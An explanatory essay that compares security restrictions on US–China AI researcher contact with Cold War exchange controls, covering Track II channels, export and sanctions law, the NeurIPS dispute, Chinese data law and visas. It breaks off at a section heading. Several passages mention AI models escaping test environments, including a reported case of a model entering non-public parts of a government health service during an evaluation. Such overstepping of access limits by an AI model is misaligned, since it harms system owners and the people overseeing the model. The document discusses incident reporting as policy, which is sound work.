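# Security restrictions on contact between American and Chinese AI researchers, compared with Cold War exchange controls

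## How researchers' meetings carry technical proposals between rival governments

American and Chinese AI researchers meet, correspond and write papers together under a growing number of security restrictions. US export controls limit the technology that an American may share with a Chinese colleague. Visa rules affect who can come to a meeting, funding conditions affect who can collaborate, and investment rules limit dealings between companies. American and Soviet scientists also worked under heavy controls, but some of their unofficial meetings gave their governments technical ideas for arms control. Comparing the two periods bears on whether experts in one country can still get a technical proposal to officials in the other.

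A channel here means a recurring arrangement through which experts from two rival countries exchange ideas that may reach their governments. A technical proposal is specific enough for engineers to test, such as a monitoring method, a measurement standard or a format for reporting incidents. A general appeal for responsible AI doesn't qualify because it can't be tested.

The biggest difference between the two periods is that states held the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, while companies hold much of what is known about the most advanced AI systems. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a recorded conversation between two former US officials, R. David Edelman observed that no state has a monopoly on AI, which private companies developed with a lot of help from universities. Because researchers publish a large part of AI research, experts have more to talk about than nuclear scientists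 had, but the facts they most need may be held by a firm with its own reasons for not sharing them.

Organised contact between American and Soviet scientists began in the late 1950s, with a government exchange agreement in January 1958 and a programme of reciprocal visits between the two national academies of sciences in 1959. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), many American university scientists had hoped for a channel relatively free of government interference. But the Soviet institutes belonged to the state, US agencies helped to pay for the American side, and both governments watched the exchanges and could stop a visit by refusing a visa. Secrecy also hid much of Soviet science from outsiders completely. Unofficial talks about nuclear arms took place within this system, at the Pugwash conferences (private gatherings of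 scientists that began in 1957) and later between committees of the two academies.

Official US–China talks on AI have resumed after a two-year gap, but restrictions have continued to tighten. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records a September agreement on an AI dialogue, with an exchange due in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The September talks on incident alerts did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Two months later, just after the presidents met in Shenzhen, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new US curbs on AI chips among the strains on the détente. Both governments have also tightened their rules for researchers.

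### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks are unofficial but include some officials, and Track II talks are among private experts and former officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in the early 1980s, according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), so the term is newer than much of the Cold War practice it now describes.

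The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives an example of Track 1.5 diplomacy, a dialogue on nuclear strategy that two American policy institutes ran, one after the other, from 2004 to 2019. Think tank experts, retired officials, and serving American and Chinese officials and officers took part. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported in August on a more recent meeting in Beijing, where representatives of Chinese government agencies met with think tanks and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, with AI on the agenda.

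The longest-running Track II dialogue on AI and security is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Track II talks are usually off the record, but their results can be published. In October 2025, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met privately in Beijing for four days and produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which lists the members of both delegations.

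These categories are approximate. "Private" describes the American participants better than their Soviet and Chinese counterparts, because Soviet academy institutes were government bodies and Tsinghua is a state university.

William Perry, a former US defence secretary, defined Track II as dialogue between non-officials that fills the gap in official dialogue, and the National Committee on American Foreign Policy repeats his definition in *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*. In the Brookings conversation, Edelman said governments find Track II useful because officials don't have time for a hundred hours of dialogue or a fifty-page study of every question, so they rely on outsiders who do. The outsiders can also try out ideas that a government would not want to propose itself, and the government keeps "total deniability" about the results. Ryan Hass, the other speaker, said he had met scepticism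 about Track II both in government and since leaving it, and Global Brief notes that some governments have complained that such dialogues intrude on official policy-making.

### One proposal, from a private meeting to an official's desk

Suppose an American and a Chinese engineer, who both test AI models for dangerous behaviour, attend a Track II meeting in Singapore and discover that they define a "serious incident" differently. The American would count a model that broke out of its test environment even if it did no damage, while the Chinese engineer would count only damage to outsiders. If their governments exchanged warnings using these definitions, China would not report breakouts that harmed no outsiders. The United States would expect to hear about them and might take the silence as concealment.

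The researchers draft a one-page form for reporting AI incidents. It has fields for what the system did, when its developer noticed, whether it is still running, which outside networks it reached, and how sure the reporter is of these answers. A severity scale down the side lists a deadline for notice at each grade.

Back home, each engineer tests the proposal by trying the form on incidents that are already public. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes one candidate, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Two careful people could easily disagree about how serious this was, because the model crossed a border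 and entered a government system but caused no known harm to anyone. When the engineers grade an incident differently, they know which line of the form to rewrite.

At a third meeting, the group agrees on a text. A former American official takes it to an old colleague who now works on the subject in Washington, and a Chinese professor puts it into a memorandum for a ministry. Before acting on it, officials ask a technical agency whether the deadlines are realistic and a lawyer whether companies could be made to comply. They also try to find out whether their counterparts have seen the same paper. If the answers are good enough, a government presents the proposal as its own at the next official meeting. The proposal has then moved from Track II (unofficial talks) to Track I (official talks), though the engineers may never learn what happened to it.

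*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommends a standing body to agree definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. The proposal is modelled on an existing arrangement under which the American and Chinese militaries consult about safety at sea. IAPS had earlier published a provisional version of the notification idea for comment in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. In September 2026 the US government proposed its own notification system to Chinese officials, as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. The resemblance doesn't prove that the government's proposal came from the institute's, and deniability makes such influence hard to trace.

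The official version of the incident channel still lacked details that a form could supply. As of 17 November, EconoTimes had found nothing in public statements on who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable, or what either side should do after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that drew on interviews with Track II participants and someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, raised much the same questions about which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

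### Five things a channel needs

The imagined form reached a desk because five conditions held. Without any one of them it would have stopped on the way.

1. The experts could lawfully share its content.
2. The right people could meet.
3. Somebody paid.
4. The participants knew enough of the restricted facts to judge whether it would work.
5. Officials were willing to receive it.

Whether researchers may lawfully discuss a proposal depends on its content, so they can still discuss much in a field with many secrets. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* sorts subjects by whether discussing them could spread knowledge of how to build systems with more offensive capability or reveal how capable one's own systems are. Both dangers are a matter of prudence more than of law. The paper rates risk assessment before a model's release, outside audits, "red lines" for development and some technical safety methods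 as unlikely to pose either danger. The same is true of a blank incident form, but worked examples of completed forms are harder to share safely, because a full account of how a model escaped its test environment is also a set of instructions. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested "selective sharing", which China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes as starting with limited information about incidents, including material that is already public.

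One meeting is rarely enough, so it matters whether the same people can keep coming back. The engineers above needed three meetings, and in the Brookings–Tsinghua rounds Hass saw sessions that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden progress.

These channels depend on funding, so they can shrink even when no one bans them. Exchanges between the American and Soviet academies reached 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s. By the early 1980s they had dropped to 50, and the National Research Council attributes the fall to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, the US agency that paid for them.

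Outsiders most easily overlook the need for some participants to know restricted facts, even if they don't disclose them to one another. A 24-hour notification deadline is useless if developers typically take a week to notice that anything has happened, and only someone who has worked with their monitoring systems will know that. Whether a government could check the other side's report by its own means may be classified. If nobody in the group knows such facts, it will produce a form that the first competent reader rejects. Official delegations have the same problem. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for each side to pair senior officials with technical experts, and cites the stalled Geneva talks of 2024 as the reason. Hass blames the same failure on poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas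 of the agenda. The explanations are compatible, and a Track II group with informed members could have helped with either problem.

A government can receive a proposal without accepting it, as long as an official responsible for the subject reads it and can pass it on. Even this is uncertain for AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with something to contribute, from the National Security Agency to the Treasury, none of which is clearly responsible for reducing AI risk with other countries. China's bureaucracy is structured differently but has a similar problem. An expert with a good paper may not know whom to send it to. Chan adds that a "green light from the top" matters on the Chinese side, and the resumption of official talks has helped with that.

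### When a restriction disqualifies a channel

A channel is disqualified for a given proposal when it cannot carry it, which can happen in three ways. Passing the proposal on may be unlawful, so participants must either keep quiet or risk prosecution. The channel may be empty, meaning that it exists and may even hold meetings but lacks the people or knowledge the proposal requires, whether because of a refused visa, a lost grant or a secrecy rule. Or the proposal may go unreceived because no official will take it. An official who reads the incident form and rejects it on its merits has still received it, so that rejection does not disqualify the channel.

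Whether a restriction has closed a channel depends on the proposal. Researchers cannot lawfully use a channel to share a method for monitoring advanced chips if explaining it would mean releasing controlled technology, but they may still be able to use the same channel to share a reporting form.

Most restrictions have a milder effect, either narrowing the contact or delaying it. Narrowing removes some subjects or people but still lets the proposal through, as when the engineers drop the worked examples and keep the form. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars and workshops with the Soviet academy over the treatment of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, but it let individual visits continue and exempted the new talks on arms control, so the contact could still carry arms control proposals. Delay makes the proposal arrive late, after a visa has taken six months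 or a lawyer has spent months on the draft. A long enough delay can turn into disqualification if the two governments have by then settled on their own form and no official will reopen the matter to consider the engineers' version.

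## Export controls and sanctions: what researchers may tell one another

Two bodies of American law govern what a researcher may send or say to a Chinese colleague. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls, which cover goods, software and technical information. The Treasury runs the sanctions, which cover dealings with particular people and organisations. Neither bans scientific conversation with Chinese researchers in general, and most of what academic AI researchers tell one another falls outside both. The legal risk comes from material that nobody plans to publish, such as a company's own records of how its model got out of a test environment, or a draft that a Track II group wants to keep private.

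### The export test

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to information only if it counts as "technology", which is roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce, operate or repair an item. An argument that governments should warn each other about AI incidents isn't technology. A blank reporting form probably isn't either, since nobody could build or run anything with it. A working design for a chip that reports its own location clearly counts as technology.

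Researchers can export technology without shipping anything. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a person releases technology by letting a foreigner inspect something that reveals it, or by explaining it to a foreigner in speech or writing, whether in the United States or abroad, so a sketch on a whiteboard in Singapore can be an export.

Information the public can already get is exempt from export controls, except for some encryption software and ready-to-use files for making firearms. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, information counts as published once anyone may subscribe to it, read it in a public library, hear it at an open conference or find it on a public website. An author may also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author, a journal's reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, provided the author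 intends to make it public if it is accepted. Research meant for publication is exempt "whether it is ever accepted by scientific journals or not", according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

Unpublished results can still be exempt from export controls if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, § 734.8 of the regulations, defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion covers the results of the research but not controlled technology used in it, so a university team that borrows controlled chip designs from a manufacturer can publish its findings but can't give the designs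 to a Chinese visitor. Work still qualifies if a sponsor reviews the manuscript for its own trade secrets or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. If the researchers accept a real limit on publishing, the exclusion lapses until that limit ends. The section doesn't restrict the exclusion to universities, so an AI company's safety team can rely on it for work the team is free to publish.

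Exporters must check everything else against the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a classification number and the reasons it is controlled. Those reasons determine which destinations require a licence. Advanced AI chips, and the technology for designing and making them, are on the list and need a licence for China. Most ordinary software isn't on it and falls into a catch-all class called EAR99, which usually needs no licence even for China.

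Stricter rules apply when the recipient is on the Entity List. For each organisation on the list, BIS specifies which items need a licence, and for many Chinese universities, such as Harbin Institute of Technology, it has specified everything subject to the regulations, including EAR99 items. In September 2025 a rule extended the same treatment to firms at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, an American will need to know who owns a colleague's start-up as well as where the colleague teaches. The regulations also restrict some exports for military use in China, and they bar Americans from supporting certain military intelligence bodies, even without supplying a controlled item.

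This part of the test had no close counterpart in the Cold War. The Entity List dates from 1997, and the earlier controls on the Soviet Union applied mainly by country, so a Soviet physicist faced much the same rules at any institute.

These controls also apply inside the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an American who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil has exported it to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Sharing such material with a Chinese doctoral student in California therefore counts as an export to China, while sharing it with a Shanghai-born colleague who is now a Canadian citizen counts as an export to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to releases to US permanent residents or naturalised citizens, as BIS's *Deemed exports* explains, and it covers source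 code but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

If a release needs a licence, the researcher or employer applies to BIS, which consults other departments. For many listed universities, the review starts from a presumption of denial. Civil penalties don't require intent to break the law, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. An institution may therefore be heavily penalised for wrongly permitting an email, but faces no penalty for wrongly forbidding one.

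### Model weights

In January 2025, BIS added an export control specifically for model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and existed on paper for almost two years. It covered certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The law firm King & Spalding noted that it left out open-weight models and any closed-weight model trained with fewer than 10^26 computational operations.

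The control never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, rescinded it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this also removed the weights entry, number 4E091.

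The Commerce Control List now has no entry specifically for model weights. Weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download count as published and are exempt. Sending private weights to an Entity-listed university would presumably still require a licence, as sending any other unpublished software would. For unlisted recipients, the main barrier is now the firms' own secrecy.

The November rule replaced the old approach with controls on computing power. Data centres abroad now need a licence to give companies headquartered in China remote access to large amounts of computing power. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capacity, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Two academic groups running a joint safety experiment would rarely come near that threshold.

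### One researcher and three attachments

Suppose an American who tests models at an AI company wants to send three things to a colleague at an Entity-listed Chinese university: a paper she has published, the company's unpublished evaluation code, and a draft protocol for monitoring large training runs.

A researcher at an American company can send a published paper to a colleague at a Chinese institution on the Entity List. US export regulations don't apply to the paper because it is public, and the Entity List restricts only items covered by those regulations. She can also discuss the paper's contents. But if the colleague asks how she got the experiment to run, and the answer is a trick her company has never disclosed, that answer isn't public and the regulations may apply to it.

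She can't send the code without a licence. The company has chosen to keep it private, so it is neither published nor the product of fundamental research. It is probably EAR99, because nothing on the control list obviously describes software that tests a language model for dangerous behaviour. She could send EAR99 code to an unlisted Chinese university without a licence, assuming no military use, but she needs one for the listed university, and BIS would probably refuse. Compiling the code first wouldn't help, because the object-code exception applies only to deemed exports and she is sending the file abroad. She wouldn't need a licence if the company published the code, but that is the company's decision, and it may fear that developers would train their models to pass the test.

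The protocol is the hard case because the answer depends on what the two of them plan to do with it. If they are writing it together as a paper, § 734.7 lets her send him drafts as a co-author. If it grew out of open university research, § 734.8 also protects it. If they intend it as a technical standard, § 734.10 may help. CustomsMobile's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives that section's heading as "Patents and standards-related activity", and the provision excludes from the controls much low-level technology that people exchange while writing a standard for publication. BIS began making such allowances in 2020, after American engineers, unsure what they could say, had held back from standards meetings that Huawei attended.

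But if the protocol is for a Track II group whose members have agreed to share it only with each other and their two governments, they do not intend to publish it, and none of these exclusions clearly applies. Any part that counts as technology then needs a licence before it can go to the listed university, even if it is harmless. Governments like Track II because they can deny involvement, but American export law is most lenient when researchers intend to publish.

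A sensible group would split the document and publish the engineering (what to measure, in which units, how often). Its political judgments, such as which government might accept inspections first, can stay private because they aren't technology. Splitting wouldn't help with an appendix that relies on a chip maker's confidential designs. Such an appendix is controlled technology, and sharing it with any university in China, listed or not, would need a licence.

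### Where the exclusion came from

American universities won the fundamental research exclusion after a dispute over Soviet scientists. In February 1980, two months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the American Vacuum Society was about to hold an open meeting in Santa Barbara on bubble memory, a way of storing data in tiny magnetic regions. None of the material was secret, but the Commerce Department told the organisers that speaking in front of scientists from the Soviet bloc would be an export and might need a licence. The society withdrew its invitations to those scientists and asked other foreigners to promise in writing not to pass on what they heard to communist countries.

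A year later the presidents of Stanford, MIT and three other universities protested to the government that such readings of the export rules would make ordinary teaching unlawful. The pressure grew anyway, and in August 1982, days before an optics symposium of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE) in San Diego, the Defense Department objected to unclassified papers from research it had funded. Authors withdrew more than a hundred of them.

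The government had a serious case for restricting exchanges. In April 1982 the CIA published an account of a large programme, directed by Soviet leaders, to buy or steal Western technology for weapons. Officials often cited precision grinding machines that an American firm had sold legally in the 1970s. They believed the machines helped Soviet factories make bearings for missile guidance. The CIA listed scientific exchange as one of the programme's routes. Soviet visitors often had ties to military work, and they tended to ask to visit laboratories in fields where the Soviet Union was behind.

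The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had by then asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the question. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel, which heard classified briefings and reported in September 1982. The panel accepted that a significant amount of American technology had been transferred, but found that it had gone by many routes and that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. This is plausible, since a factory that wants better bearings, for example, gets much more from a grinding machine than from a paper on metallurgy.

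The panel described a small grey area in which the government could reasonably restrict unclassified university work. A technology fell into this area only if it met all four criteria. It had to be developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production methods. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. Finally, the United States had to be the only source of the knowledge, or the only other sources had to be friendly countries whose controls were as good. Even then, the panel preferred mild measures, such as letting an agency comment on a manuscript but not block it.

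Frontier AI meets most of these criteria, arguably better than bubble memory did, but it fails the last one because China is itself a leading source of AI research. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports an analysis which found that China overtook the United States in papers presented at the field's main conference in 2025, and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. Restricting what American researchers may share therefore withholds less from China than it did from the Soviet Union. The unpublished methods of a few American companies do still meet the last criterion, and they are roughly what the present rules restrict.

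Three years later, President Reagan's administration turned the panel's argument into policy with NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive commits the government to leaving the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, an agency must classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. This was meant to stop officials from restricting unclassified science, as they had in Santa Barbara and San Diego.

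The directive has two gaps that matter for AI. First, it allows restrictions provided for by statute, including export controls, so researchers can't rely on it alone and depend on § 734.8 for protection. Second, it covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it expressly separates fundamental research from "industrial development". These limits excluded little of what academic physicists did in 1985, but they exclude much of today's work on the most capable AI systems. The directive partly anticipated this, warning that "a more significant problem may well develop" as universities, government and industry worked more closely together.

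### Signs of narrowing in 2026

The exclusion is still in force and its wording has hardly changed, but it is under indirect pressure. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (March 2026), a law firm briefing, describes American officials as affirming open research while redefining the conditions on which they will accept it. In January the Defense Department's research arm announced stronger security measures for the fundamental research it funds. In November 2025 the White House science office had asked the public how to protect "dual-use research", including work outside defence, without overburdening researchers.

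In a draft amendment to the annual defence act, some members of Congress proposed requiring universities with Pentagon money for research on export-controlled items to keep track of the researchers after they left, and to report any later work with designated foreign organisations to the Commerce Department. The proposal failed. Its drafters were worried about the knowledge researchers would take with them. Under the fundamental research exclusion, that knowledge had not been a concern, on the theory that researchers would soon publish it.

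Most of the proposals now under consideration, including a federal rule on grants, work through funding. They can still reduce the amount of research covered by the exclusion in § 734.8, which protects only researchers who have accepted no national security restrictions. The section's notes give examples of such restrictions, including a government right to withhold permission to publish and limits on foreigners' participation. A professor who signs a grant with such a clause loses the exclusion for the results until she has satisfied the clause and is free to publish. Congress and the funding agencies could therefore put a large part of university AI research under export control without changing the export rules.

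### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the AI conference at which China had just overtaken the United States, nearly excluded many Chinese researchers by mistake. On 23 March the California foundation that runs the conference published a handbook for the December meeting in Sydney. The handbook said that the foundation could not provide "services" such as peer review and publication to people representing sanctioned institutions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) described this as the first time NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the handbook widened an existing ban.

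The scope widened because the handbook linked to a broad government database of organisations under American restrictions, which included Chinese telecom firms and AI companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk. The restrictions on an organisation in such a database can differ greatly depending on which list it is on.

| List | Run by | What Americans may not do | What it means for a paper submitted for publication |
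|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury | Provide almost any service, or deal in the listed party's property | Review may be unlawful |
| Chinese military-industrial companies list | Treasury | Trade in the company's publicly traded securities | None |
| Entity List | Commerce | Export specified items without a licence | None, because § 734.7 exempts it |

Huawei and SenseTime are on the second and third lists but not on the first. An American pension fund can't buy SenseTime's shares, and an American firm can't sell it advanced chips without a licence, but neither rule applies to reviewing a paper by a SenseTime employee.

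Chinese organisations reacted within four days. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, announced that it would take no more applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS 2026 (*Statement*, 2026). It would spend the money on domestic conferences, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars, and would stop recognising papers that NeurIPS accepted. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, quotes CAST's complaint that NeurIPS had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

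Later the same day NeurIPS withdrew the rule and apologised. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. NeurIPS's corrected *Institutional Eligibility* page excludes only SDNs and people who represent or are affiliated with them. The timing suggests that the boycott sped up the correction, but NeurIPS's explanation is also believable, since the original rule made no legal sense. The corrected page wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department.

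The Wire China found in April that CAST had kept its penalties in place after the apology. Some Chinese scientists had turned down invitations to help run the review process, and a former area chair for the conference said many of his peers would not submit, because people in China might consider it "politically incorrect" and hold it against them later. CAST and other national bodies had begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

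The effect on NeurIPS submissions is less clear. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese researchers kept submitting to IJCAI, another leading AI conference, after the China Computer Federation lowered its official ranking, and that visa problems kept them from attending. Researchers evidently don't always follow their professional bodies, but CAST's refusal to count NeurIPS papers at all gives young scientists a much stronger reason to stay away than a lower ranking does.

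The engineering society IEEE made a similar mistake before NeurIPS did. In 2019 it barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the company went on the Entity List (The Star, *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, 2026). IEEE lifted the ban within days, once the Commerce Department had confirmed that peer review was allowed.

In an earlier case, Treasury officials told IEEE in 2003 that it needed a licence to correct the grammar or reorder the paragraphs of a paper from Iran, which was under American embargo. IEEE had already stopped editing such papers. In April 2004 the Treasury reversed itself and agreed that peer review and copy-editing were permissible. Publishers sued over the remaining restrictions, and that December the Treasury issued a general licence, which nobody has to apply for, covering most publishing work with authors in Cuba, Iran and Sudan.

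The Treasury's 2004 reversal on peer review makes it doubtful that even NeurIPS's corrected rule is necessary. The Treasury relied on Congress's exemption of "informational materials" from most sanctions programmes. But it was addressing authors in an embargoed country, not blocked persons, so a careful lawyer has some reason to advise refusal. A conference also has more to fear from reviewing a paper it shouldn't have, which could get it into trouble with the Treasury, than from refusing one it could have reviewed, which normally upsets only the author. In March 2026, unusually, the disappointed authors had the backing of a national association that could make refusal damaging to the conference.

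Individual researchers don't have that protection, and their caution is harder to document. A computer scientist at a large American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side", though his own research is public and so outside the controls. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was the conference's communications chair in 2025, said that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. The same article cites Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Export rules alone don't explain the decline, because visa refusals and the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that fell largely on scholars of Chinese descent, also discouraged collaboration. An American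 engineer who wrongly believes the law forbids her to discuss a published method will say as little at a Track II meeting as one who is actually forbidden.

### China's own limits

Chinese researchers must satisfy a separate set of laws, which are broader and vaguer than the American ones. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use goods, technologies and services, including technical data about them. Article 2 defines an export as the transfer of a controlled item out of China, or the provision of one by a Chinese citizen or organisation to a foreign person or organisation. Like the American deemed export rule, the second part of this definition can apply to a conversation inside the country, such as one in a Beijing laboratory. As worded, it also applies to Chinese citizens abroad.

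The statute has no general counterpart to § 734.8 for AI researchers to rely on, though narrower measures have included exemptions for science. When the Ministry of Commerce put controls on rare earth technology in October 2025, it counted teaching, joint research and employment as ways of exporting it, but exempted technology already in the public domain or in basic scientific research. These exemptions show that Chinese officials know the American model and can copy it when they want to. The ministry suspended the controls the next month.

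China controls exports of civilian technology under the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, which took effect in 2002. The regulations cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation, and an accompanying catalogue lists the technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. In August 2020 the responsible ministries added two AI entries to the restricted list, one for technology that recommends personalised content based on data analysis and one for interactive AI interfaces, including speech recognition. The holder of a restricted technology must get preliminary approval before starting substantive negotiations with a foreign party, and then a licence for the contract. Neither entry obviously covers methods for testing models or reporting incidents, but an evaluation built on a company's recommendation system could fall under the first.

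The data rules affect technical cooperation on AI safety more directly. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires officials to grade data by the harm its misuse could cause, and "important data" may leave the country only after a security assessment. Ministries and regions decide which data is important, so for some time a careful university had to treat almost any dataset as possibly important. The Cyberspace Administration of China eased this in March 2024. Under its provisions on cross-border data flows, an organisation need not treat data as important unless the authorities have notified it or publicly designated the data as important. Data from academic cooperation can go abroad without an assessment if it contains neither important data nor personal information.

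Measures issued in 2018 by the State Council, China's cabinet, also require scientists to deposit government-funded data with their institution before publishing a paper in a foreign journal, if the journal requires them to supply the data. The institution can then see what data is going abroad and object. The United States has no such general rule for unclassified research. The Chinese requirement is closer to Soviet practice, in which authors needed a certificate that a manuscript contained nothing secret before sending it anywhere.

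Under these rules, the Chinese engineer could probably send the blank incident form and comment on the American's drafts, since the form contains no data and no listed technology. A completed form about a real incident at a Chinese company may be restricted. If the attached logs include users' conversations, the company needs a legal basis under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 before it sends them abroad. If the incident affected a power grid or a bank, the logs may count as important data. Article 36 of the Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the government's approval, so the company might need approval if the American recipient were an FBI office.

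## Entry visas and permission to leave

The two engineers who drafted the incident form met in Singapore. If they had met in Washington, the Chinese engineer would have needed an American visa, a border officer's approval on arrival and, depending on the employer, the Chinese government's permission to leave the country. Different officials make each decision, and any of them can prevent the visit.

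### Getting into the United States

The visa depends on the purpose of the trip. A student applies for an F visa, and a researcher who will spend months in an American laboratory usually applies for a J exchange visitor visa. A B-1 business visa is enough for a two-day workshop. The State Department's *U.S. Business Visas (B-1) and Allowable Uses* lists scientific conferences and seminars as permitted purposes, and allows an American host to cover travel and living costs but not pay a salary.

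At the interview, a consular officer can issue the visa, refuse it, or hold the case while other agencies look into the applicant. For scientists, the usual check is Visas Mantis, a security review meant to catch people who might unlawfully take sensitive technology out of the United States. Chodorow Law Offices, an immigration practice, has seen waits of more than a year, including one client who waited eight years. Visas issued after this check have limited validity, so someone who attends a dialogue every six months may have to repeat the check. The firm, which criticizes American visa policy, also reports that the check has caught scientists who were hiding ties to the People's Liberation Army.

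Trump's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) also suspends entry on F and J visas for Chinese citizens with certain ties to an organisation in China that "implements or supports" the country's "military-civil fusion strategy", which the text defines as acquiring foreign technology and diverting it to military use. Taking money from such an organisation, or ever having worked, studied or done research there, is enough, even if the applicant has done nothing wrong. The proclamation exempts undergraduates, green card holders, spouses of Americans, and people in fields that officials judge to be of no use to the strategy. It has no end date, and President Biden kept it in force.

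Applicants can't easily tell whether the proclamation covers them, because the State Department has published neither the list of organisations nor the list of exempt fields. Its fact sheet does list AI as a covered field. The organisations most likely to be on the list are seven universities with long-standing ties to the arms industry, including Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. But a State Department paper claimed that more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for secret military research, and Chodorow Law Offices counts Tsinghua and Peking among them. If consular officers treated those credentials as grounds for refusal, they would exclude much of China's AI faculty from long visits.

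The presidential proclamation restricting visas does not seem to have amounted to a general ban on Chinese students. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021), a page the university later updated, reports that many of its Chinese students continued to get visas and that a few graduate students were refused. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by 8 September 2020, and a spokeswoman quoted by The Express Tribune called the people affected "a small subset" of Chinese students and scholars. Consular officers refused another 1,964 visas in fiscal year 2021. The number of refusals in later years is unclear from the department's statistics.

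The proclamation doesn't apply to someone attending a short meeting on a B-1 visa. A Beihang professor whom it bars from spending a semester at Berkeley can still apply to speak at a workshop there. An organiser who asks for a J visa out of habit may lose a speaker who could have come on a B-1. A B-1 applicant still has to satisfy the consular officer and may have to wait for the security review. Nobody outside the government knows how many Chinese scientists are refused at this stage, because the State Department publishes visitor visa refusal rates by nationality but not by profession.

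### The Pentagon list of June 2026

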